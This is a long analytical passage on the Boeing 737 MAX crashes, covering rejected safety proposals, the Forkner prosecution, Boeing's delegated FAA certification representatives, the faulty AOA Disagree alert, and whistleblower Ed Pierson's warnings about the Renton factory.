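A year later, Boeing engineers who studied accidents in which crews lost control of the airplane wrote a memo recommending that synthetic airspeed be added to both the NG and the MAX at the next suitable software update. They counted 1,493 deaths on board Boeing aircraft in such accidents from 2002 to 2011. They noted that the 737 was the only Boeing model that could not replace false air data on its displays with correct data, and that a false airspeed could set off a stick shaker the crew could not stop. A Boeing vice president signed the memo, according to the Seattle Times investigation *Boeing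 whistleblower* (Gates, Miletich and Kamb, 2019).

The investigation drew on an internal ethics complaint by Curtis Ewbank, one of the engineers behind the proposal. Ewbank wrote that managers rejected synthetic airspeed twice because of "cost and potential (pilot) training impact", and that Teal then refused it for the same reasons. Rick Ludtke, who worked with Ewbank, told the reporters that the program's leaders had a general rule against adding anything "not required for function or certification". Ludtke had heard from a manager that Boeing had promised Southwest "$1 million per tail" if the MAX required simulator training. Teal and Leverkuhn both told the committee's staff that they had been largely unaware of the Southwest contract. If all three accounts are accurate, Ludtke knew more about this promise than the program's leaders did.

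Boeing kept a new system that warned pilots about excessive bank, even though it also endangered the Level B target, and argued with the FAA about the training. Synthetic airspeed was easier to drop because the rules did not require it.

Some of Ewbank's former colleagues remembered the decision differently. Ray Craig, the chief pilot on the MAX until 2015, called Ewbank "very sharp, very dedicated" but said that safety was paramount at Boeing and that he did not remember synthetic airspeed being "ready to go". Carlo Ruelos, the engineer who first championed it, thought it was ready because the MAX had a more powerful air data computer than the NG. Leverkuhn said he learned of the proposal from the press, and that the program sometimes turned down changes because of schedule or cost, or because they offered "functionality that wasn't required".

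Ludtke and Ruelos believe the system would probably have prevented the crashes, since it would have caught the false angle-of-attack readings and could have kept MCAS from using them. Ewbank was more careful, and wrote that nobody could say for certain. All three had pushed for the proposal, but none of them was thinking of MCAS in 2014, when it was still weaker. Gates and colleagues point out that Boeing could have gotten the same protection more simply by having MCAS compare the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors. The episode is therefore better evidence of how Boeing weighed safety proposals than of what caused the crashes.

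Ewbank left Boeing in April 2015, dissatisfied with the MAX program, and returned in November 2018 to work on a different airplane. He filed the complaint in April 2019, seven weeks after the second crash. "The fear of retaliation is high, despite all official assurances," he wrote, adding that co-workers had privately told him they feared for their jobs. He waited until after both crashes because he feared retaliation, according to Fox Business' *Boeing cut 737 Max safety system to save money*, which relied on the New York Times.

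Ewbank's complaint also alleged that the European regulator had once asked whether Boeing knew of further cases of a problem it had found with the 737's automatic throttle. Ewbank said he found five and his manager decided not to report them. Boeing declined to discuss the complaint. In a statement to CNN (2019), it said it offered employees "a number of channels for raising concerns and complaints" and protected their confidentiality.

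Ewbank's 2014 proposal went through ordinary engineering meetings, without needing a confidential channel, and reached the chief project engineer, who rejected it. Ewbank was afraid to complain about the rejection afterwards, and by the time he did, the MAX was already grounded.

### The pilot manual

On March 30, 2016, Boeing's program leaders approved the stronger, low-speed version of MCAS. A few hours later, Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the Flight Crew Operations Manual. He told an FAA official that the software was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and worked only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". That was a fair description of the original MCAS, but not of the version Boeing had approved that day.

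The FAA agreed to the deletion. The officials who allowed it did not learn about the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. In January 2017 Forkner also asked the agency to remove MCAS from the training tables that list the differences between the NG and the MAX.

No evidence has emerged that anyone coordinated the two events, though the timing looks bad. Leverkuhn said he did not know about the request when Forkner made it. Teal answered "I don't recall" to four questions about it. Both thought someone should have told Forkner and his team about the redesign, but neither was sure anyone had. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which could not interview Forkner, found no evidence either way.

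Boeing was slow to change its position after the Lion Air crash. In January 2019, three months after the crash, it told the FAA that its rationale for leaving MCAS out of the training material "remains valid". Dan Carey, who led the union for American Airlines pilots, called the failure to tell crews about MCAS a "huge error of omission".

### Forkner's two jobs

Forkner worked with the FAA on training for MAX pilots and also had to make sure that they would not need a simulator. In September 2013 he prepared a presentation that listed training "no greater than level B" among the ground rules for the airplane. In December 2014 he wrote to a colleague that if Boeing lost Level B, the blame would be "thrown squarely on my shoulders".

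The target affected even small decisions. While drafting checklists with a colleague in July 2014, Forkner proposed presenting one trimming technique to regulators as a "very intuitive basic pilot skill". The colleague doubted that it was still intuitive for younger pilots and those who had come to rely on automation. Forkner agreed this was probably true, but said it was "the box we're painted into with the Level B training requirements". Neither of them seems to have felt free to act on this sensible safety concern.

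As the decision approached, he asked Teal and Leverkuhn to intervene with the FAA's evaluators, warning that anything above Level B would be "unrecoverable" for early customers because there were too few simulators. In November 2015 he called failure to win Level B for the bank-angle warning "a planet-killer for the MAX". When the FAA provisionally approved Level B in August 2016, Forkner emailed the news to 40 colleagues with five exclamation marks in the subject line. Boeing gave his team a service award the next month.

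After certification he turned to the airlines. In March 2017 he wrote to a Boeing sales director that the company "will not allow" simulator training to become a requirement and would "go face to face with any regulator" who tried to impose it. In June he told one airline there was "absolutely no reason" for its pilots to use a MAX simulator, because the procedures were essentially the same. The airline dropped the idea. That same week he told a colleague Lion Air might want simulator training, "maybe because of their own stupidity". In December he boasted of saving Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$".

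A simulator session in 2017 might not have saved anyone, because instructors who had never heard of MCAS were unlikely to teach crews how to handle its failure. But Boeing reversed its position in January 2020 and recommended simulator training for every MAX pilot. The New York Times reported that pilots in recent simulator tests had not used the right emergency procedures. Two days later, Boeing apologized for its employees' messages, including Forkner's.

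Few people at Boeing were better placed than Forkner to ask whether pilots should know about MCAS. He understood the airplane, worked on the manuals and the training, and dealt directly with the FAA officials who would decide. But raising the question would have endangered the no-simulator target he was responsible for protecting, and he expected to take the blame if Boeing missed it. The FAA's evaluators were supposed to scrutinize that target, but they depended heavily on him for facts about the airplane.

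His managers could have corrected for this if they had seen it. Forkner did not report to Teal or Leverkuhn, and both said they had not known about his messages or his pressure on airlines. Teal said he had been so confident of Level B that he did not recall discussing it with senior management.

### The simulator messages and the trial

In November 2016, while the FAA was still finishing its work on the MAX, Forkner told a colleague in a chat that MCAS was acting at low speed in the simulator and that he had unknowingly misled regulators. In 2021 a federal grand jury in Texas indicted him on charges of deceiving the FAA's evaluation group and scheming to defraud Boeing's US airline customers (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Texas, *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*). AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case* reports that prosecutors dropped two of the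 six charges before trial, leaving four counts of wire fraud.

The prosecution argued that Forkner had found out about the expansion of MCAS and kept it from the FAA, which made his request to the agency in January 2017 look like a cover-up. Prosecutors said his motive was the pressure to hold down costs. Stacey Klein, the FAA official he dealt with, testified that he had lied to her by saying MCAS would never activate in normal airline flying. The defense replied that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the expansion and that he had told Klein what he knew. According to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, his lawyers also said the message was a complaint about the simulator, not about MCAS.

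Boeing's MAX simulators had many faults, which makes that reading of the message more plausible. In February 2018 an employee counted 180 discrepancy reports on the one at London Gatwick. When a colleague asked whether they would put their family on an airplane whose pilots had trained on it, the employee answered "No". In April another employee wrote that the schedule left no time to correct the problems, and that they had objected to the plan "repeatedly since day 1". Boeing said in 2020 that these messages dated from early in the simulators' service life and that all the simulators now worked effectively.

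On March 23, 2022, the jury acquitted Forkner on all four counts after less than two hours of deliberation, according to Koenig's Associated Press report, *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*. His lawyers had called him a scapegoat, and some in aviation agreed. AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution* reports that the defense had prepared, but did not need, a presentation in which an FAA test pilot argued that the indictment was "detracting from the real lessons".

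The acquittal means that the prosecution failed to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, which does not establish that nobody told Forkner. But the defense's account fits what Teal and Leverkuhn said two years earlier, when they could not say whether he had been told. If that account is right, Boeing changed a flight-control system without telling the person who described it to the regulator, which is a worse organizational failure than one dishonest pilot would have been.

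### The criminal case against Boeing

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States. On the same day, it entered a deferred prosecution agreement to drop the charge if Boeing kept certain promises for three years. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's evaluation group about MCAS. According to FLYING, an aviation magazine, Forkner was the only Boeing employee to face criminal charges, so after his acquittal no individual had been convicted of the deception that Boeing had admitted.

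In January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with the Justice Department was due to end, a panel blew out of a MAX in flight. The department concluded in May that Boeing had broken the agreement, and in July Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December. Under a new administration, the department signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing on May 29, 2025, and agreed to seek dismissal of the charge.

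Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the families, and safety and quality measures. It could also choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor, according to Fortune (2025). O'Connor granted the dismissal on November 6, 2025, saying he had no authority to refuse it even though the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026).

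Families of the victims asked the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, to intervene. On March 31, 2026, the court held that the Justice Department had not violated their rights under the Crime Victims' Rights Act (Fifth Circuit, 2026). Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and was now calling it too late. The families asked the full court to review the decision. It declined in May 2026, saying it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). The dismissal remained in force, leaving Boeing without a criminal conviction over the MAX.

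## Boeing employees certifying on the FAA's behalf

Forkner dealt with the FAA as a Boeing employee, and the agency's staff could take that into account. Boeing's authorized representatives had a more awkward job because they acted for the FAA while Boeing supervised them and ranked them for raises and layoffs. Boeing had about 1,500 of these representatives by 2019. During the MAX program, some of them learned things about the airplane that the FAA did not know, but did not report them to the agency.

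### A layer between the engineer and the regulator

The FAA used to appoint individual engineers to act for it. Some worked for manufacturers and others were independent consultants, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. The FAA now authorizes the company instead, under a system called Organization Designation Authorization that it finished introducing in 2009, and Boeing chooses and manages its own representatives. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure attributed the change partly to the workload of FAA specialists, who had been getting too many questions from Boeing's representatives. Boeing managers and "AR Advisors" took over passing certification questions to the agency.

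The Joint Authorities Technical Review panel found that representatives could contact the FAA's Boeing office directly only to clear up technical points about a documented method of showing compliance. The panel thought this prevented "free communication of issues/concerns". The office had only 24 engineers, six of them senior, or about one engineer for every 60 representatives.

A former Boeing safety engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that engineers under the old system "knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they did not decide as the FAA would. That may overstate the risk, since the FAA rarely removed anyone. In one case, the agency became worried about an engineer's work in 1997 and took more than three years to remove the engineer. But representatives under the old system at least had someone at the FAA they could call.

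In February 2016 one of the Boeing employees certifying on the FAA's behalf complained by email that some Boeing groups gave the FAA detailed plans for testing and certification while others gave it none. The employee wrote that this resulted in "no confidence that the FAA is understanding what they are accepting" and called it a "crisis in confidence".

### The 2016 survey

That same year, with the MAX in flight testing, Boeing surveyed its representatives about undue pressure. A whistleblower later gave the committee the results, in a Boeing presentation dated November 2016. Of more than 520 respondents, about 200 (39 percent) perceived potential undue pressure, and four-fifths of that group had encountered it in more than one situation. Twenty-nine percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In their comments, respondents mentioned heavy workloads, schedule pressure, and the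 confusion of serving as both the FAA's representative and Boeing's expert on the same subject.

The 39 percent figure is imprecise. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure sometimes wrote that these people perceived "potential" undue pressure and sometimes that they had experienced it, which is a stronger claim. An engineer could have answered yes because a manager asked every morning when a finding would be ready, or because a manager threatened a bad review. If Boeing had about as many representatives in 2016 as in 2019, only a third of them took part. The true share could be higher or lower, because people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer and people who feared for their jobs less likely. The results also don't show how many of the 200 worked on the MAX, or whether anyone approved something they would otherwise have rejected.

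The survey does show that Boeing knew, before the FAA certified the MAX, that many of its own representatives felt their independence was under strain. Teal and Leverkuhn, who led the program, told the committee's staff that they knew of the survey, and neither thought undue pressure was a significant issue. When a member of Congress asked Muilenburg about the 39 percent in October 2019, he replied that 97 percent of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. His reply did not address the concern, because people who know how to report pressure can still expect to suffer for doing so.

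Hamilton, the chief engineer, told the same hearing that Boeing regularly trained managers in how to treat representatives, and that the FAA had audited the company's follow-up and agreed with it. But the Transportation Department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that the FAA had opened a formal compliance action over undue pressure in November 2018. Boeing asked for three extensions before it replied, and the FAA did not accept the reply. The agency then opened two more investigations of possible undue pressure, in June 2019 and March 2020.

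### What the FAA did not hear

The committee identified four cases, some more damning than others, in which representatives on the MAX program did not tell the FAA what they knew. One concerns the 2013 plan for describing MCAS to outsiders, and another concerns the documents that recorded the ten-second result. None of the representatives involved in either case seems to have objected.

The representative in the 2016 case, by contrast, raised doubts about MCAS with colleagues after the June test flight but did not take them to the FAA once the colleagues had settled on their "easy fix". The remaining case, from 2017, concerned a cockpit alert that did not work.

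The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepted that not all four cases broke a rule, but it blamed the representatives for a "too-narrow view of compliance requirements". That seems a little unfair, because their task was to decide whether the design met the regulations, and no rule required them to report doubts beyond that. An engineer who accepted a colleague's explanation had nothing left to report, and one who didn't would have had to go around the people responsible for contact with the FAA.

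### The AOA Disagree alert

Although MCAS used only one of the MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors, the cockpit displays were supposed to compare both and show an "AOA DISAGREE" message if the readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. This alert was standard on every MAX. Boeing also sold an optional gauge, the AOA Indicator, which showed pilots the angle itself. Fewer than one in five MAX airplanes had it.

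The alert failed on all the others because of a software mix-up. Boeing first told Collins Aerospace, which supplied the display software, to make the alert depend on the optional gauge. Boeing reversed that instruction in November 2014, and Collins delivered software without the link. In May 2015, Boeing reported a fault in a different warning, which did belong to the gauge, and Collins's repair linked the alert to the gauge again. Boeing tested the repair in July, saw that it fixed the reported fault, and accepted it without noticing the change to the alert.

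Boeing discovered the mistake in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the MAX. An internal review decided that the missing alert did not affect safety, so Boeing postponed the repair until 2020 to release it with a later model, the 737 MAX 10. An authorized representative agreed to the delay. Some employees thought pilots should at least be told, and one wrote in October 2017 that "we need a bulletin" on "what they may be missing". A colleague suggested a routine notice to airlines instead, because pilots had no procedure that depended on the alert. Boeing drafted the notice but never sent it, and Collins believed that Boeing had told its customers.

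For more than a year, Boeing kept building and delivering airplanes on which the alert did not work. Airlines had about 200 of them by the time of the Lion Air crash. The pilots' manual Boeing supplied to Lion Air in August 2018 still described the alert as if it worked. Neither Lion Air nor Ethiopian Airlines had bought the gauge, so neither airplane that crashed had a working alert.

Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the angle-of-attack disagree alert was not critical to safety because it did not call for any particular action by the crew. An FAA review board agreed in February 2019 that its absence was not an unsafe condition. The alert plausibly would not have helped the two crews that crashed, since they already had too many warnings and another one would not have revealed that MCAS existed.

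The alert could have been more useful on the ground than in the air. The replacement sensor on the Lion Air jet was off by 21 degrees, twice the difference needed to set off the alert. The captain who landed the jet safely the night before the crash wrote up the airspeed and altitude warnings he saw. He would probably have written up this alert too, which would have pointed the mechanics to the sensor before the next morning's flight. Indonesia's investigators concluded that crews lacked valid information about what was going wrong because the alert was missing.

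Boeing's behavior after the crash also weakens its case for waiting. It sent Collins new software requirements in mid-November 2018, and the FAA certified the repair on February 25, 2019. In a May 2019 statement, after news reports about the alert, Boeing blamed the supplier's software, which it had tested and accepted, and said its senior leaders had not known about the problem. Muilenburg was more direct that October, telling Congress, "We made a mistake." Hamilton said he was not sure why Boeing hadn't told its customers.

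The breach of the rules is clearest in this case. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, wrote to the committee in July 2019 that once the alert was part of the approved design, Boeing had to install it in working order on every MAX it built, whether or not safety required it. The representative may well have been right that the fault was not dangerous, but it was for the FAA to decide whether Boeing could keep delivering airplanes that did not match their approved design for three years. The FAA heard about the fault only after the Lion Air crash. As of September 2020, the committee knew of no penalty against Boeing for the breach.

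### FAA managers and their own engineers

Telling the FAA might not have been enough, because its managers sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favor. The clearest example on the MAX concerns the cable that moves the rudder. Designers must limit the harm from fragments if an engine breaks apart. In 1989, fragments from a DC-10's engine cut the lines that powered its controls, and 112 people died in the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa. When the FAA reviewed the previous 737's rudder cable in 1997, it warned Boeing that new engines would mean another review.

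The MAX had new engines, and its rudder cable was still exposed. In 2016 the FAA offered Boeing a way to comply without changing the design. At least six of the agency's specialists refused to agree, and an expert panel concluded in January 2017 that the offer fell below the minimum level of safety. The manager responsible replied that the agency had followed its rules and procedures. Two months later the FAA certified the airplane. The committee counted at least 18 FAA officials, including 13 technical experts, who had recommended against the decision.

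Boeing and the FAA also disagreed over lightning protection on the 787. The plane's wings are largely carbon fiber, which conducts electricity poorly, so Boeing had put copper foil on part of them to carry away lightning strikes. It later built about 40 sets of wings without the foil before the FAA had approved the change. The FAA office that oversees Boeing rejected the change on February 22, 2019. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that manufacturers "can produce anything they want" at their own financial risk, as long as they don't deliver it without approval. One FAA official thought Boeing was gaming the system, since managers would find it hard to make the company scrap 40 finished sets.

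The earlier dispute was about the 787's lithium batteries. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified in 2019 that during certification a colleague had proposed enclosing them in a steel container, but managers left the decision to Boeing's own certification unit, which decided against it. In January 2013 batteries on two 787s caught fire or gave off smoke, and the FAA grounded the fleet, then required a steel container.

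A manager is entitled to overrule an engineer, and engineers can be too cautious. The rudder cable played no part in either MAX crash. Only the battery dispute has been clearly tested, and the engineer was right. But in a survey of the FAA's aviation safety branch that ended in February 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the certification service said outside pressure was interfering with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the branch replied, so this survey has the same weakness as Boeing's. One employee wrote that meetings with Boeing felt like "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". A Boeing representative might reasonably have wondered whether raising a concern with the FAA would achieve any more than raising it at Boeing.

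### Why the FAA still delegates

Certifying the 787 took 200,000 hours, according to Mike Sinnett, the airplane's chief engineer. Without Boeing's staff, that work would have occupied all 24 engineers in the FAA's Boeing office full-time for about four years, and they also had the 737, 747, 767 and 777 to look after. The FAA could hire more people, but many of those with the right experience already work for manufacturers.

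Defenders of the system also point to its record. US airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, a figure Elwell was still citing in May 2019, after both MAX crashes. That is an impressive record for the airlines but a poor measure of certification, because it excludes the 346 people who died on the MAX, an airplane the FAA had certified but foreign airlines were flying.

A stronger argument for delegation is that a manufacturer's engineers know the airplane best, and the MAX partly supports it. A Boeing representative questioned MCAS's reliance on a single sensor in 2015, when few people at the FAA knew enough about the system to do so. Delegation had put a knowledgeable person in the right place but had not given that person a good way to reach the regulator. The FAA had also delegated too much. It originally planned to review the MCAS safety documents itself, but later handed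 that review to Boeing.

Even the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure did not call for an end to delegation. It wanted better training for representatives, closer FAA supervision, and a direct way for them to raise doubts with the agency. Those changes would not solve the problem that representatives who raised doubts would still work for Boeing.

### The 2020 Act and the question of pay

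In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve the people a manufacturer selects for its certification unit. The company may not forbid them to talk to the agency. A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who interferes with a unit member's work for the FAA now breaks the law and can personally face a civil penalty. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about any system that can change an airplane's flight path without a pilot's command, and about failures they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic. The FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates findings on a critical new feature.

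These rules would have worked better in some of the four cases than in others. The ten-second result would almost certainly have had to go to the FAA, because Boeing's documents described the outcome as catastrophic. Boeing would also have found it harder to present MCAS as a small addition to an older system. The ban on interference would have made little difference, since there is no sign that anyone pressured the representatives in these cases. The right to call the FAA would have helped with the AOA Disagree alert only if the representative had thought there was something to report.

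The Act did not change who employs the representatives. Boeing reorganized the unit's management to give the representatives more protection. Congress had ordered a panel of outside experts to examine the system, and in February 2024 the panel reported that the changes had made retaliation less likely. But the panel also wrote, as quoted by Fortune, that "the restructuring, while better, still allows opportunities for retaliation to occur". It was particularly concerned about salary and furlough ranking, which is the order in which a company sends people home when work runs short. Boeing answered that it had taken important steps and had more to do.

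The panel found that Boeing had opportunities to retaliate against representatives, but its finding does not establish that the company had cut anyone's pay for an unwelcome decision. Such retaliation would be hard to prove, because a manager who can't overturn a decision can still give the representative a slightly smaller raise, which has many innocent explanations. The suspicion that this might happen can be enough to put pressure on a representative. The surest remedy would be for someone outside Boeing to set the representatives' pay and ranking, but that would make them close to FAA employees and bring back the question of who would pay for them all.

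### A signature for a delivery date

In September 2025 the FAA said it was seeking $3.1 million from Boeing for safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Most were quality control faults at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington, and at a supplier in Kansas, and some related to the panel that blew out of a MAX in January 2024. The FAA also found that Boeing had interfered with the independence of safety officials.

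A Boeing employee pressed a co-worker who was acting for the FAA to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the co-worker had already determined that the airplane did not comply with the standards. Boeing paid the full US$3.1 million fine in January 2026, but the payment became public only that September, when Reuters published *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026).

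This was an obvious case of schedule pressure, about three years after Congress had outlawed interference by supervisors. In the four earlier cases, the representatives had agreed with their colleagues or let the matter drop, and the FAA's rules did little to make them do otherwise. Here the representative had reached a clear and correct finding, and someone else at Boeing wanted a different one. The FAA's action shows that it could detect and punish at least one such attempt. It is much harder to know how many others succeeded, because a signature given under pressure looks like any other.

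Ryan (2026), in *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*, quotes the FAA as saying it had used its "maximum statutory civil penalty authority". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had led a Senate investigation of Boeing, thought the fine inadequate and said Boeing could easily absorb it "as the cost of doing business". Based on Moody's earlier estimate of Boeing's earnings per MAX, the total penalty for hundreds of violations was at most about a quarter of what Boeing earned on one airplane.

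## A factory manager's warning at Renton, 2018

Ed Pierson was a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington, where his group supported the production lines. He had no role in certifying the MAX and did not know about the flaws in MCAS. He feared that exhausted workers doing jobs out of sequence would build a hidden defect into an airplane. In June 2018, four months before the first crash, he warned the executive who ran the 737 program. After the crash, he warned Boeing's chief executive, lawyers and board.

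### The line in 2018

Renton builds the MAX, the older Next Generation 737 and the P-8, a Navy patrol aircraft based on the 737. Boeing raised the factory's output from 42 airplanes a month in 2014 to 47 in 2017 and 52 in June 2018. It planned to reach 57 in 2019 but never did. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure mistakenly treats these as rates for the MAX alone. The two MAXs that crashed were the 172nd and 239th built and first flew three months apart, which suggests Boeing was building about 22 MAXs a month.

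In January 2018 Muilenburg told investors that the increase was on track and that the company was not seeing problems "out of the ordinary". But suppliers were delivering fuselages, engines and hundreds of smaller parts late. When a part is missing, workers can move the airplane along and install the part later, somewhere else. This out-of-sequence work makes mistakes more likely and harder to spot.

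Pierson (2019) gave several measures of the line's condition in his written testimony to Congress, *Statement of Edward F. Pierson*. The Seattle Times had reported others in September 2018, after he left.

| Measure, 2018 | Figure | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished airplanes parked outside | 38 on June 9 | Pierson |
| Jobs behind schedule | More than ten times normal | Pierson |
| Jobs behind schedule | About 26,600 on August 30, and 31,000 a week later | Seattle Times |
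| Airplanes leaving the factory on time | Often below 10 percent | Pierson |
| Planned overtime | More than doubled | Pierson |
| Recorded quality problems | Up more than 30 percent | Pierson |

Pierson did not publish the data behind his figures. Some of the rise in quality problems could reflect higher output, but output grew by only about 11 percent. The newspaper's figures came from other sources and support his, and its reporters found people who had worked nine weekends in a row. Boeing acknowledged "production challenges". The factory was almost certainly in trouble.

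Managers made some of the trouble worse by replacing the short daily meetings in which crews handed over work between shifts with one large meeting per shift. There, program leaders questioned junior managers about delays in front of a hundred or more colleagues. Pierson thought many of those delays were beyond the junior managers' control.

### The email and the meeting

Pierson skipped several levels of management on Saturday, June 9, and emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 program. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020) printed their correspondence in the record of its December 2019 hearing. Pierson wrote that the workforce was exhausted and that schedule pressure was leading people to get around established processes, "either deliberately or unconsciously". They might, for example, miss an inspection or not notice that a test had failed. "Frankly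 right now all my internal warning bells are going off," he wrote, adding that for the first time in his life he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing airplane.

He recommended reminding everyone that quality and safety mattered more than delivery dates, and shutting down the line until crews had finished the airplanes outside.

Campbell replied before seven the next morning. He agreed that safety and quality came before schedule and promised to remind his team that day, as the manager had recommended. He did not mention the more expensive recommendation, to shut down the line.

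Pierson and Campbell met on July 18, more than five weeks after Pierson's first email. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure criticized Boeing for the delay, but Pierson had not asked for a meeting in that email. He asked for one on July 9, and Campbell met with him nine days later.

Pierson gave the only detailed account of the meeting. He says he proposed stopping the line again, and Campbell answered, "We can't do that. I can't do that." Pierson replied that he had seen the military stop operations over lesser safety problems, and Campbell said, "The military isn't a profit-making organization." Pierson's account is probably close to what was said, because he described the same exchange in an email to Boeing's lawyers in February 2019, ten months before he testified, and they did not dispute it in their reply.

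Campbell had a point, though he put it badly. About 600 companies supplied parts for the MAX, and a stoppage would have hurt many of them as well as the airlines waiting for airplanes. According to the Seattle Times, managers later gave the same answer to workers who asked for a pause, and also mentioned the stock price. But Boeing had thousands of MAX orders, and a month's pause would have delayed about 52 airplanes. Campbell knew roughly how much harm a stoppage would do, but he had no comparable estimate of the risk of continuing production.

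Pierson had asked for engineering and quality staff to study the defects from the previous quarter and decide whether Boeing needed to warn any customers. By his account, Campbell bristled at the idea and then agreed to it. Pierson recorded this in an email the next day, along with Campbell's promise to find out which employees were working too much overtime. Campbell thanked him and wrote that his teams were already working on how managers spoke to employees, but did not mention the defects.

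Pierson had been a Navy officer for 30 years and had planned to stay at Boeing for several more years. He retired on August 1, largely because he thought management was not taking the problem seriously. Before leaving, he gave copies of the emails to colleagues he hoped would follow up. As far as he knows, Boeing never acted on his recommendations.

Muilenburg told Congress in October 2019 that Boeing had looked at each work location in the factory, added some quality checkpoints and reported back to Pierson. Pierson says nobody reported back to him. Muilenburg also said that Pierson had left the factory by then, so Boeing seems to have taken these steps after Pierson retired. When DeFazio asked whether Boeing had slowed the line in response to the warning, Muilenburg answered, "Sir, we did not change the production rate."

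### The letters after Lion Air

The Lion Air jet that crashed on October 29 had made its first flight on July 30, two days before Pierson retired. He spent weeks calling Boeing's communications office, trying to reach the employees who were helping the Indonesian investigators. After a Norwegian MAX made an emergency landing in Iran in December, he wrote to Muilenburg. He asked to speak to Boeing's lead on the investigation and warned that he would go to the authorities if they had not spoken by January 7.

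On January 7, a Boeing lawyer called Pierson. Pierson says it was Michael Luttig, the company's general counsel, while the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure names Padraic Fennelly, one of Luttig's assistants. Over several calls that month, Pierson proposed a team of experts from outside the program to examine the production records and interview people on the factory floor and senior managers. On February 7 he sent the lawyers an email that made, by his count, about 35 assertions about the factory in 2018. He described overloaded inspectors, electrical equipment left out in the rain, and wires that were cut, pinched or the wrong length.

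Fennelly replied a week later, after reviewing the concerns with the leaders directly responsible for 737 production and quality. He wrote that Boeing's data gave no sign of "embedded quality or safety issues" and that every airplane went through rigorous inspection before delivery.

This is a weak answer, because Pierson had reported that the inspectors were among those who couldn't keep up. He also told the board in a February 19 letter that the leaders who had reviewed his concerns had themselves watched the factory deteriorate. He asked the directors for an independent assessment and for confirmation by April 15 that they had acted. None of them replied. On March 10 the Ethiopian Airlines jet crashed. Two days later, Pierson told the board he was going to the regulators. David Calhoun, one of the directors he had written to, later replaced Muilenburg as chief executive.

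The NTSB interviewed Pierson by phone in June 2019. His lawyer then asked the agency to share his information with the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators. In August the agency answered that his concerns "fall outside the scope of the NTSB's role", because it was only assisting the two foreign investigations. It added that one of its representatives had read his material and would call with any questions. The agency described its role under international rules accurately, but it did not tell Pierson whether the Indonesian or Ethiopian investigators would see what he had sent.

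The FAA took longer. Pierson's lawyer wrote to its head, Steve Dickson, in September 2019, enclosing a binder of documents, and the agency logged the letter as a report to its safety hotline. The lawyer objected that Pierson was describing a culture rather than a few isolated faults. After two more letters, the FAA still had not interviewed Pierson by the hearing on December 11. Representative Sean Patrick Maloney asked Dickson and a colleague how many production workers the agency had interviewed at Renton, and neither could give a number.

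Under pressure from members of both parties, Dickson promised to do more. By March 2020 the FAA had interviewed more than a dozen Renton employees and spent three hours with Pierson. But at the end of August, the agency had still not contacted the first person on Pierson's list of suggested witnesses.

### Did the factory cause the crashes?

Pierson thinks the factory's problems may have contributed to the crashes. He argues that on both flights an angle-of-attack sensor failed first, and MCAS reacted to its false reading. These sensors have a long record of reliability, so he asks why two of them failed on nearly new airplanes from a factory with frequent wiring problems. He also found 13 other incidents on new MAXs, which together with the crashes involved about 4 percent of the MAXs delivered.

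In a statement about Pierson's testimony, Boeing called the connection between factory conditions and the crashes "completely unfounded." It added that no investigating authority had found that factory conditions contributed to the crashes, and that Pierson had never identified a particular defect.

The evidence on Lion Air favors Boeing. The sensor that gave MCAS false readings was a refurbished replacement for the one Boeing had installed at Renton. A mechanic had replaced the original because it was faulty, but Indonesia's investigators traced the fault to a loose loop of fine wire that the sensor's manufacturer had caught in epoxy. Temperature changes in service gradually broke the wire. Rushed work at Renton would not explain that fault, and an inspector there probably could not have found it.

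The Ethiopian Airlines crash is harder to assess. That jet first flew on October 30, 2018, the day after the Lion Air crash and nearly three months after Pierson left, but by all accounts the factory had not recovered by then. The Chronicle's *Boeing whistleblower points to past electrical wiring defects in 737 Max* describes documents he released later, including a Boeing record of many electrical problems that workers found while assembling the airplane. Ethiopia's investigators agreed with him in their final report in December 2022, blaming the false readings on electrical faults that dated from production. The NTSB publicly disagreed, arguing that the evidence pointed to a bird or some other object knocking off the sensor's vane. Workers also had a chance to fix the problems they found during assembly. The NTSB's explanation seems more likely, but the official investigations were not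 unanimous, contrary to what Boeing's 2019 statement might suggest.

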